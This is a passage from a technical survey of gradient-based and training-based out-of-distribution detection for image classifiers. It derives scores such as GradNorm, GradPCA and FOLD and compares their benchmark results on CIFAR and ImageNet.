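Both expectations can be correct, because they concern different labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where $t_k$ is the probability that the target label gives to class $k$. The table adds up the absolute values of these differences for two predictions and two targets.

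| Prediction | Target: the predicted class | Target: uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.13 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The confident prediction gives the smaller sum when the target is the predicted class and the larger sum when the target is uniform. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that expected gradient norms often approach zero for familiar data. That is plausible for losses similar to the training loss, but it does not apply to a uniform target.

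For the all-classes label, Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and passes each logit through a sigmoid function $\sigma$. Apart from a constant factor, the derivative is then $\sigma(z_k) - 1$, which depends on the overall level of the logits, so either group of images could have the larger gradient in the last layer. The small trained network learns from examples which group has the larger gradient in each layer, but for a detector that only compares the gradient's size with a threshold, the direction must be set beforehand.

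### GradNorm in the last layer

GradNorm's loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the uniform distribution $u$ over $C$ classes with the softmax output $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k - \log C$$

The last term is constant, so the gradient is the average of the ordinary cross-entropy gradients for all $C$ labels. The gradient with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/C$.

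The last layer computes each logit from the feature vector $h$ as $z_k = \sum_i W_{ik}h_i + b_k$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to one weight is the derivative for its logit times the feature it multiplies:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial W_{ik}} = h_i\left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

GradNorm takes the L1 norm of this gradient, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Every entry is a product of a feature part and a class part, so the sum factors in the same way:

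$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \|h\|_1 \cdot \sum_k\left|p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right|$$

With three classes, a familiar image might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and features with an L1 norm of 4. The probabilities differ from one third by 0.567, 0.283 and 0.283, which add up to 1.133, so the score is 4 × 1.133 = 4.53. An unfamiliar image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and features with an L1 norm of 3 has a score of 3 × 0.333 = 1.0. The familiar image has a higher score because its prediction is more confident and its features are larger.

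With the predicted class as the target, the formula gives a gradient L1 norm of $2(1-p_{\max})\,\|h\|_1$. If familiar images have both higher confidence and larger features, $1-p_{\max}$ is smaller for them but $\|h\|_1$ is larger. These differences partly cancel, which makes the predicted class a poor target here.

### Results on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The outliers came from iNaturalist (plants), Textures, SUN (scenes) and Places (scenes). The table gives averages over the four datasets.

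| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| L1 norm of the features alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Output term alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |

Neither factor worked well alone, but their product accepted about 16 percentage points fewer outliers than energy or the feature norm. On a DenseNet-121, GradNorm's FPR95 was 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for energy. The improvement shrank on larger networks. Within the ResNetv2 family, FPR95 rose from 55.8% to 66.2% when the network became three times as wide.

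The choice of layer made a large difference. Gradients from the first three of the network's four blocks gave FPR95 values between 72% and 74%, the fourth gave 65.1%, and all the weights together gave 69.4%. The last layer alone gave the best result, 54.7%, and required the least computation. Changing the target to the predicted class raised FPR95 on the SUN scenes by 48 points, to about 95%, which is what random scores would give.

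The choice of norm mattered just as much. Mean FPR95 was 76.8% with the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the gradient, and 83.6% with a norm that keeps only the largest entry. Huang and colleagues suggest that higher-order norms give too much weight to large entries. With 1,000 classes, the L1 version of the output term is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and 1/1,000. This sum is 1.998 if the network is certain of one class and 1.996 if it splits its probability equally between husky and malamute, while the L2 version falls from 1.00 to 0.71. The L1 norm therefore hardly falls when the network is unsure between a few similar classes, and it mainly depends on whether the remaining probabilities have dropped well below 1/1,000.

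At a softmax temperature of 1/16, almost every prediction becomes a near-certain choice of one class, so the output term is nearly constant and only the feature norm still separates the images. FPR95 was 70.95% at this temperature, practically the same as for the feature norm alone. A temperature of 1 gave the best average. Huang and colleagues compared norms, layers and temperatures on the same four outlier datasets that they used for the main results, although they describe GradNorm as having no settings to tune. The best norm also varied between those datasets. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.8 reduced FPR95 from 61.4% to 33.4% on Textures but raised it from 50.0% to 66.3% on iNaturalist.

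### The same score without a gradient

Once the score has been factored, it can be computed from the features and probabilities of a forward pass, without a backward pass. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) based their critique in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* on this point. If GradNorm is only the product of a feature norm and a measure of confidence, its success is not evidence that gradients contain special information.

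They also designed a gradient score of their own, ExGrad, to see whether the uniform target was essential. For each possible label $k$, ExGrad computes the L1 norm of the gradient, then averages these norms using the network's own probabilities as weights. In the last layer, this gives

$$\sum_k p_k \cdot 2(1-p_k)\,\|h\|_1 = 2\,\|h\|_1\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

The result tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, so a detector has to reverse its sign. In the worked example, the values before reversal are 1.48 for the familiar image and 3.72 for the unfamiliar one. If the L1 norm of the familiar image's features were 12 instead of 4, its value would rise to 4.44 and it would look less familiar than the unfamiliar one. In GradNorm, the same increase would make the image look more familiar.

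Igoe and colleagues compared the scores in six small tests, each with one of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the training data and another as the outliers. They also repeated Huang and colleagues' ImageNet test with the same network and outlier datasets. The table gives mean AUROC.

| Score | Six small pairings | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GradNorm's output term alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
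| GradNorm, last layer | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad, last layer | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Energy times the L1 norm of the features | 89.6% | 87.9% |

On the small datasets, GradNorm's output term alone did better than GradNorm in five of the six pairings. The exception was the CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, where GradNorm had an AUROC of 99.5% and the output term 94.8%. On ImageNet, the feature norm clearly helped, but multiplying it by energy worked slightly better than GradNorm. Replacing the L1 norm with one with an exponent of 0.3 raised the AUROC of the energy product to 91.7%, although Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they found this exponent by searching on the test data.

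The results support Igoe and colleagues' main claim about GradNorm, which also follows from the algebra. They are less helpful for deciding what to use instead, because the better choice depends on the network. ExGrad's poor ImageNet result is also not fully explained. The conflict between its two factors may contribute, but when Igoe and colleagues reversed the output term so that both factors should favour familiar images, the product reached only 74.8%, compared with 79.9% for the reversed output term alone.

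### Do earlier layers reveal missing features?

Igoe and colleagues also criticize the idea behind Lee and AlRegib's method, which they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most of a well-trained network extracts features that already work for familiar inputs, so an input that requires a large change in the network must be novel.

They object that the gradient for a single image does not measure how hard it is to learn anything general. To fit one image to a uniform label, the network only has to change its output for that image. It can do so without learning new features, and the loss does not penalize it for worsening its predictions for other images. They describe both GradNorm and Lee and AlRegib's method as using a uniform target. This is inaccurate for Lee and AlRegib's method, which uses an all-classes label with binary cross-entropy, but the objection applies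 to any label for a single image.

To test the hypothesis, they designed a score called BatchGrad, whose loss includes the test image and one correctly labelled training image from each class. Reducing this loss requires the network to fit the test image while still classifying the others. If missing features caused the large gradients, gradients from the whole network should detect outliers better than those from the last layer, which extracts no features. Instead, the last layer did better, with a mean AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 78.7% for the whole network.

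That average depends entirely on one classifier. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the whole-network version scored about 50%, which is chance. In the other four pairings, the two versions averaged 92.9% and 92.8%. The test therefore provides no evidence that earlier layers help, and only weak evidence that they harm detection in general.

The algebra covers only the last layer, so the argument based on it can be disputed. A gradient in an earlier layer depends on that layer's activations and on every layer above it, so one cannot compute it from the final features and probabilities. The whole-network scores of Igoe and colleagues also combine all layers into one number, which can hide a difference that appears in only some of them. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) keep a separate number for each set of weights or biases,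 as in the 2020 method. They use a network's "purview" to mean the extra capacity it would need to represent inputs unlike its training data.

For a classifier of handwritten digits, they found that gradient sizes separated digits from other images throughout the network, while activation sizes and loss values overlapped for the two groups. The separation was smaller for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and smaller still for one trained on ImageNet. They take this as a sign that varied training data give a network features that also suit many unfamiliar images. Across 24 combinations of network, training data and outliers, their method had the highest AUROC in 17.

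As in the 2020 experiments, however, a small network learned from gradients of the same outlier dataset that it was tested on. Even so, the method had trouble with near-OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 85.8%, compared with 87.7% for the top probability, which requires no outlier data. Its AUROC was 99.9% on resized scenes from the LSUN dataset but 92.2% on a corrected version of those images, so the small network may have learned partly to recognise how the images had been processed.

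Marking only the predicted class as correct, instead of all classes, lowered AUROC on house numbers only slightly, from 99.9% to 99.8%. One would expect this if the trained network learns the direction of the difference from examples. The result also makes the all-classes label seem less important than the argument for it suggests.

Huang and colleagues tested the 2020 method more realistically on ImageNet by training its small network on gradients from random noise, so that it saw none of the test outliers. Its mean FPR95 was 70.2%, close to that of energy and well above GradNorm's 54.7%. On Textures, however, it wrongly accepted 43.4% of the images, compared with 61.4% for GradNorm, so the list of gradient sizes can contain information that GradNorm misses. Lee and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one type of image alteration meant to fool the classifier could detect other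 types. With a ResNet-18, one such detector had an AUROC of at least 90% on five other types but only 60.5% on a sixth, compared with 90.2% when trained on that type. Gradients from earlier layers may therefore be useful when examples of the expected outliers are available, but these results do not show that these gradients measure missing features.

### When unfamiliar inputs have larger features

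GradNorm relies on familiar images having larger features. When they do not, multiplying by the feature norm can reverse a ranking that the output probabilities alone would get right. Suppose an unfamiliar image has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a feature L1 norm of 7. The prediction is less confident than the one for the familiar image in the earlier example, but the score is 7 × 0.733 = 5.13, higher than the familiar image's 4.53.

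This especially affects classifiers with few classes and very confident predictions. With ten classes, the output term is 1.8 when the classifier is completely certain and 1.6 when the top probability is 90% and the rest is spread evenly. A 13% larger feature norm is enough to cancel that difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that GradNorm performed close to chance on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, with an AUROC of 54.9% for near-OOD images and 57.6% for far-OOD images. Huang and colleagues had reported 93.1% for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, and *GradOrth* (2023), which introduces another gradient-based detector, reports almost the same figure for GradNorm on a DenseNet. Lee and colleagues also ran GradNorm on several networks to compare it with their own method. The results show that the score depends strongly on the network.

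| Training data and network | Tested by | AUROC of GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Huang and colleagues | 93.1% on average |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | *GradOrth* | 93.0% on average |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Lee and colleagues (2023) | 68.1% to 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Lee and colleagues (2023) | 58.9% to 70.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Lee and colleagues (2023) | 97.3% to 98.1% |
| SVHN, DenseNet | Lee and colleagues (2023) | 37.7% to 42.5% |

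The papers use different outlier datasets, but those in the last four rows are nearly the same. For the DenseNet trained on house numbers, the AUROC is below 50%, so outliers usually scored higher than familiar images. Reversing the score would improve detection for that network but make it much worse for the ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

A likely cause of GradNorm's poor CIFAR-10 results is that it uses features from the end of the network. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of layers, so the size of its output hardly separated them from familiar ones. The block before it responded strongly to familiar images and weakly to unfamiliar ones.

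Yu and colleagues therefore use the norm of the activations from a chosen block as the score. To choose the block without real outliers, they cut training images into nine squares, shuffle the pieces and look for the block whose activation norm falls most. The mean FPR95 was 25.7% on the ResNet-18, compared with 29.7% for energy, and 13.5% on a Wide ResNet, compared with 28.7%. The method worked less well than others on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Müller and Hein found that natural outliers often have feature vectors with larger norms than those of ImageNet images, and they suggest that norm-based detectors may need specially trained networks.

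Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and grouped those that were statistically tied for best. GradNorm reached the top group in only one case, a fine-tuned vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet and tested on far-OOD images. Gradient scores did relatively better on networks whose training images were less tightly clustered by class. On the transformers, GradNorm improved in 25 of 32 comparisons when computed after removing the parts of the feature vector that vary little within the predicted class, and it then reached the top group in four cases.

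## The direction and structure of gradients as a signal

The length of an input's gradient measures how much a gradient step on that input would change the network's weights, and its direction shows which weights would change. The gradients (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same length, but a step along the first changes only the first weight, while a step along the second changes only the second. If the gradients of familiar inputs all involve the same few combinations of weights, a detector can flag an input whose gradient points elsewhere, whatever its length.

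### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(x)$ be a single output of the network, such as the largest logit, and $\nabla f(x)$ its gradient with respect to the weights. The neural tangent kernel is the table of inner products between the gradients of every pair of inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

An entry tells how training on one input affects the other. If a training step changes the weights by a small multiple $\eta$ of $\nabla f(x')$, the output for $x$ changes by about $\eta\,\Theta(x,x')$. Here is the table for four invented images and a network with two weights:

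| Gradient | Dog A | Dog B | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A (4, 0) | 16 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog B (5, 1) | 20 | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| Truck A (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Truck B (1, 5) | 4 | 10 | 20 | 26 |

The large entries form one block for the dogs and another for the trucks. A step that raises the output for one dog also raises it for the other, but has much less effect on the outputs for the trucks. Researchers have observed this pattern in many well-trained classifiers and call it neural tangent kernel alignment. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first OOD detector based on it.

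The pattern arises in the last layer because the gradient of the largest logit contains the feature vector in the positions of the predicted class's weights and zeros everywhere else. The gradients of two images assigned to different classes therefore have an inner product of exactly zero. For two images assigned to the same class, the inner product equals that of their feature vectors, which training tends to make similar. In earlier layers, the evidence for alignment is mostly empirical.

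### GradPCA step by step

If the gradients within each class point in nearly the same direction, the gradients of a training set with $C$ classes lie close to a subspace with at most $C$ dimensions. GradPCA finds this subspace by principal component analysis (PCA), which computes the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Applying PCA directly to gradients requires a matrix with one row and one column per weight. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features has about two million weights, so the matrix for that layer alone would have more than four trillion entries.

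GradPCA avoids this in four steps:

1. It averages the gradients of the training images in each class, subtracts the overall mean $\bar g$ from each average and places the results side by side as the columns of a matrix $G$.
2. It computes the eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\sigma_j$ of $G^\top G$, which has only $C$ rows and $C$ columns, or a million entries for ImageNet.
3. It converts each eigenvector into a direction in gradient space, $u_j = Gv_j/\sqrt{\sigma_j}$, and keeps the leading directions, which together account for 99% of the variance of the class averages.
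4. For a test input, it subtracts $\bar g$ from the gradient, projects the result onto the directions it kept and takes the share of the length that survives:

$$S_{\text{GradPCA}}(x) = \frac{\|\Pi(\nabla f(x)-\bar g)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)-\bar g\|}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection. If we omit the centring and the training gradients span the first two of three axes, a test gradient of (3, 4, 0) lies in their plane and scores 1. Projection shortens the gradient (3, 0, 4) from length 5 to 3, so it scores 0.6. Both original gradients have length 5, so a detector that measured only length could not tell them apart.

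### A one-sided guarantee

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that a low score can be conclusive evidence that an input is out of distribution. They take the smallest subspace that contains the gradients of all inputs the training distribution can produce. If part of a new input's gradient lies outside this subspace, the input cannot come from that distribution. The theorem requires the gradient to vary continuously around the input, but it holds whatever outliers look like. It does not cover inputs that score 1, so an unfamiliar image with the gradient (3, 4, 0) would pass.

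A real detector has only an estimate of the subspace, and a second theorem allows for the error. Suppose the true covariance matrix of the gradients has rank $C$, its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is $\lambda_C$, and the estimated matrix differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$. An input is then certain to be OOD if

$$S(x)^2 < 1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_C-\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\lambda_C$, the limit is 0.78, and an input with gradient (3, 0, 4), whose squared score is 0.36, is certain to be OOD. If $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of $\lambda_C$, the limit falls to 0.33, and the theorem no longer shows whether this input is OOD. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the theorem cannot show that any input is OOD.

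These conditions are hard to check. The error $\varepsilon$ depends on the unknown true distribution, and real gradients probably vary at least slightly in many more than $C$ directions. The guarantee also does not cover the usual threshold, which is set to reject 5% of familiar inputs. The theorems hold for any continuous vector computed from the input, including the features, so the guarantee is not specific to gradients.

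### Why last-layer gradients add nothing to the features

Seleznova and colleagues prefer gradients to logits and features. Logits of familiar images span all $C$ dimensions, so no direction is left over for outliers. Features of familiar images often lie near a small subspace, but an attacker can craft an outlier whose features imitate them. This should be harder with gradients, which have many more dimensions.

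By default, however, GradPCA uses only the gradients of the last layer, where the extra dimensions add no information. The paper describes reducing the logits to the single output $f$ by taking either their average or their maximum. With the average, the derivative with respect to the weight linking feature $i$ to any class is $h_i/C$, so the gradient is the feature vector copied $C$ times and scaled by $1/C$. GradPCA then gives exactly the same score as PCA on the class averages of the features. With the maximum, the gradient contains the features and the identity of the predicted class. If the network classifies all its training images correctly and we again leave out the centring, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class.

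The algebra that reduced GradNorm to features and probabilities also applies to gradient direction, and using it would save memory. Storing up to 1,000 directions for an ImageNet classifier takes as much as 7.5 gigabytes in gradient form, but about 8 megabytes as feature vectors when $f$ is the average logit.

GradPCA can also use gradients from earlier layers, which cannot be computed from the final features alone. Seleznova and colleagues found that including gradients for many more weights improved detection on CIFAR-10, though the best selection of weights differed between networks. Storing these gradients becomes impractical when there are many classes.

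*GradOrth* projects the gradient of a loss instead of the gradient of an output. It collects the features of a few training images per class (ten for ImageNet) and finds the leading directions that account for 97% of the features' total squared length. The score is the length of a test input's gradient after projection onto these directions. The stated reason is that training updates lie in the span of the training inputs, so a gradient with a small projection has little to do with what the network learned.

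In the last layer, this score also factors into an output term and a feature term:

$$S_{\text{GradOrth}}(x) = \|p-t\|_2\cdot\|\Pi h\|_2$$

where $p$ is the predicted distribution, $t$ the target and $h$ the feature vector. Compared with GradNorm, the change is that only the part of the feature vector inside the subspace counts. GradOrth measures the length of that part, whereas GradPCA measures its share. If the training features span the first two axes and the output terms are equal, the feature vector (6, 0, 8) has a higher GradOrth score than (3, 4, 0), because 6 exceeds 5, even though much of it lies outside the subspace. The paper reports FPR95 reductions of 2.7 to 8.1 points relative to strong earlier methods.

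### GAIA and the gradients of earlier layers

*GAIA* (2023) uses gradients with respect to the network's internal activations. Attribution methods use such gradients to explain a prediction by showing which parts of an image contributed to it. GAIA's premise is that these explanations become abnormal when the network classifies an unfamiliar input.

GAIA has two versions. GAIA-Z measures the share of attribution gradients that are not zero, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce fewer zeros. GAIA-A uses the log-probabilities of all classes and averages the gradients within each channel of a feature map. It then divides the average from the output end of the network by the average from the inner layers. The two averages respond to unfamiliar inputs in opposite ways, so dividing them increases the contrast. Because GAIA uses inner layers, its score cannot be computed from the final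 features and probabilities alone, which makes it a fairer test of whether a backward pass adds information.

### Six benchmark settings

Seleznova and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using two classifiers for each dataset, one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and one trained only on the dataset itself. GradPCA had the highest average AUROC in their main comparison and was among the top three methods in nearly every setting. The table gives mean AUROC for three of the six settings and includes several scores that use only features or outputs. DICE computes the energy score after removing the smallest weights.

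| Score | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 94.0% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| GradOrth | 92.9% | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| GAIA-A | 81.3% | 47.4% | 87.9% |
| GAIA-Z | 64.0% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| PCA on features | 92.6% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| Kernel PCA on features | 95.4% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 67.6% | 83.9% |
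| DICE | 93.2% | 70.6% | 91.7% |

A method without gradients did better than GradPCA in two of the three columns. In the other column, for the pretrained ImageNet classifier, GradPCA had the best AUROC but accepted 66.2% of outliers at the usual threshold, compared with 56.1% for kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can capture curved structure. GradPCA's advantage is that it never failed badly, while most of the other methods did somewhere. Since its default version is equivalent to a feature score, this consistency comes from its use of class averages and angles.

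The results for GAIA are less consistent but more informative about gradients. On the CIFAR-100 classifier without pretraining, GAIA-Z had the best AUROC, 88.6%, compared with 87.7% for kernel PCA on features, and its FPR95 was 51.3%, compared with 57.8%. GAIA was also best on the corresponding CIFAR-10 classifier. But on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z's AUROC fell below 50% on three of the six outlier datasets. Gradients from inner layers can evidently help, but a user cannot count on this without testing the particular network.

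These methods also take time to run. On a single graphics processor, GAIA processed 129 to 489 CIFAR images per second, while the energy score processed about 2,600 to 5,800. On ImageNet, GradPCA processed 103 to 128 images per second, somewhat more than nearest neighbours (88 to 89) but far fewer than the Mahalanobis distance (363 to 376) or the energy score (458 to 476). Setting up GradPCA took 90 minutes for ImageNet and two minutes for CIFAR-10.

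### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix describes how much small changes to the weights would alter the network's predicted probabilities. For one input, it averages the products of gradient entries over all labels $y$, weighted by the network's own probabilities:

$$F(x) = \sum_y p_y\,(\nabla\log p_y)(\nabla\log p_y)^\top$$

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, approximate this matrix for the whole training set with a small number of directions, which are the weight changes that most affect predictions on the training data. An input looks unfamiliar if its prediction depends on other directions, which the training data left undetermined. Because the method does not need classes, it also works for networks that predict numbers. They report that it detects out-of-distribution inputs as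 well as or better than existing methods, with less computation. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) applies Fisher information to generative models and uses the size of the gradient in each layer for detection.

Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, use the trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, for each input separately. They find that predictions for unfamiliar inputs are more sensitive to changes in the weights. In the last layer, the gradient for label $y$ is the feature vector multiplied by the difference between that label and the prediction. Averaging its squared length gives

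$$\text{tr}\,F(x) = \|h\|_2^2\,\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The second factor is the output term of ExGrad, since $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ equals $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. The trace therefore has the same weakness, in that its two factors can conflict.

Nguyen and colleagues respond by adding the signals instead of multiplying them. A summary, Paper Notes' *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, lists three terms: the uncertainty of the output, the length of the features inside a subspace that separates the classes, and the length of the rest. The sum therefore needs only a forward pass. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the summary's figures for four outlier datasets average to an AUROC of 90.2% for the product, 92.3% for energy, 93.6% for the sum and 93.8% for ViM. The sum does about as well as ViM, which has a similar form.

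### Gradient Short-Circuit

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use the gradient to decide which features to remove before computing the energy score. They take the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features and set the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero. They reason that an unfamiliar input's high logit often comes from a few features that happen to match the class, while the evidence for a familiar input is spread over many. Removing the features with the largest gradients should therefore lower an unfamiliar input's score more than a familiar one's.

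Suppose the features are 2, 4 and 4, and the dog logit weights them by 3, 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. The gradient with respect to the features is those three weights, so the method removes the first feature and the logit falls to 6. If more layers follow the features, Gu and colleagues use the gradient to estimate the new logits instead of running a second forward pass.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method had a mean FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 26.6% for energy and 15.1% for ASH. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 23.2%, 68.5% and 41.4%. Adding ASH to the method made both results slightly worse.

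This is a large improvement over scores without gradients, but it is unclear whether the gradient is responsible. When the method edits the features that enter the last layer, the gradient of a logit is that class's row of weights. It is the same for every input assigned to the class, familiar or not, so the features to remove could be listed in advance. The same applies at the final block of a standard ResNet, because only averaging and the last layer come after it. In these cases, the method removes each class's most heavily weighted features, and inputs assigned to the same class are distinguished only by their features. The gradient could differ between two such inputs only at an earlier layer.

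### Local flatness

The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how quickly the gradient itself changes. Its trace is large where the loss curves sharply and small where it is flat. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind NNGuide, measured this curvature with respect to the weights in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For an ImageNet classifier, the trace was about 26,800 on familiar images, 46,500 on near-OOD images and 61,300 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the trace was also much larger for outliers, but hardly differed between near and far ones.

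Computing curvature over all the weights is slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the features. Let $w_k$ be the vector of last-layer weights for class $k$, and $\bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$ their average under the predicted probabilities. The trace is then

$$\sum_k p_k\,\|w_k-\bar w\|^2$$

Computing this formula requires only a forward pass. The trace is large when the network divides its probability among classes with very different weights. For an even split between two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the trace is 0.5. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), as might be the case for husky and malamute, it is only 0.005. Uncertainty between similar classes therefore has little effect on FOLD, whereas it lowers the top probability as much as uncertainty between dissimilar ones. Since a larger trace suggests an outlier, the detector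 reverses the trace's sign.

Very long feature vectors push the top probability towards 100% and the trace towards zero, so FOLD first divides the features by a power of their length, as Janiak and colleagues do for the Mahalanobis distance. An exponent near 1 worked best on CIFAR-10 and one near 0.2 on ImageNet. A theorem in the paper supports the use of curvature, but only for two Gaussian classes and for outliers whose average logit is no larger in magnitude than that of familiar inputs. The condition on outliers comes close to assuming that the network is less confident about them.

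Averaged over four benchmarks, FOLD had an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 86.2% for nearest neighbours, and an FPR95 of 42.4%, the same as ViM. Combining it with ReAct raised the AUROC to 87.9% and lowered the FPR95 to 40.1%. FOLD takes about as long as an ordinary forward pass. Park and colleagues also describe how to choose the exponent without outliers. They delete the correct class's logit for familiar images, which imitates an unknown class, and pick the exponent that best separates the altered images from the originals. With this automatic choice, the AUROC was 86.2%, the same as for nearest neighbours.

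A score that uses no curvature can be compared with one that uses curvature weighted by class similarity only if both use the same rescaled features. Park and colleagues' results allow this comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. The table shows AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, original features | CIFAR-10, unit length | ImageNet-200, original features | ImageNet-200, partly rescaled |
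|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 89.8% | 92.0% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| FOLD | 89.7% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from rescaling the features to unit length, which helps the top probability almost as much. With this rescaling, the top probability even had a lower FPR95 than FOLD, 27.8% against 29.4%. The class weights matter more when there are many classes. Replacing FOLD's trace with the curvature in the logits alone, which ignores how similar the classes are, lowered AUROC on the full ImageNet from 85.7% to 84.1% but made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

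## Training on example outliers and modelling the inputs themselves

The detectors described so far check a classifier trained only on ID data for signs that an input is unfamiliar. Two other families change the training. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Generative detectors model how probable each input is and need no classifier.

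### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure in 2018. They take a finished classifier with $K$ classes and briefly train it further on a loss with two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability for an outlier $x'$. With three classes, a prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives a loss of 2.03, and an even split gives 1.10. Apart from a constant, this second term is the quantity whose gradient GradNorm measures. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text, small enough that classification accuracy hardly changed. At test time, the top probability serves as the score, as in the baseline.

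The table shows mean AUROC over outlier datasets that the networks had not trained on.

| Training data | Outliers shown in training | Top probability | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
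| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The training outliers need not resemble the ones that appear later. The house-number classifier's training outliers were all photographs from the web, yet its AUROC on emojis and other icons rose from 96.4% to 99.8%. Variety matters more than quantity. A sample of 50,000 images from the 80 million worked almost as well as a larger one, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Using noisy copies of the training images as outliers also failed, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

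The training outliers must not overlap the known classes, or the network learns to be unsure about objects it should recognise. They must not overlap the test outliers either, or the benchmark measures how well the network recognises things it has already seen. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. Other photographs of the same kinds of object probably remained, since CIFAR's images came from the same collection of 80 million.

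Experiments in *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) suggest that overlap between training and test outliers can matter a lot in outlier exposure. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with images of house numbers as outliers, FPR95 was 2.9% when the training outliers were also house numbers and 68.8% when they were 300,000 assorted web images.

### Synthetic outliers and a "none of these" class

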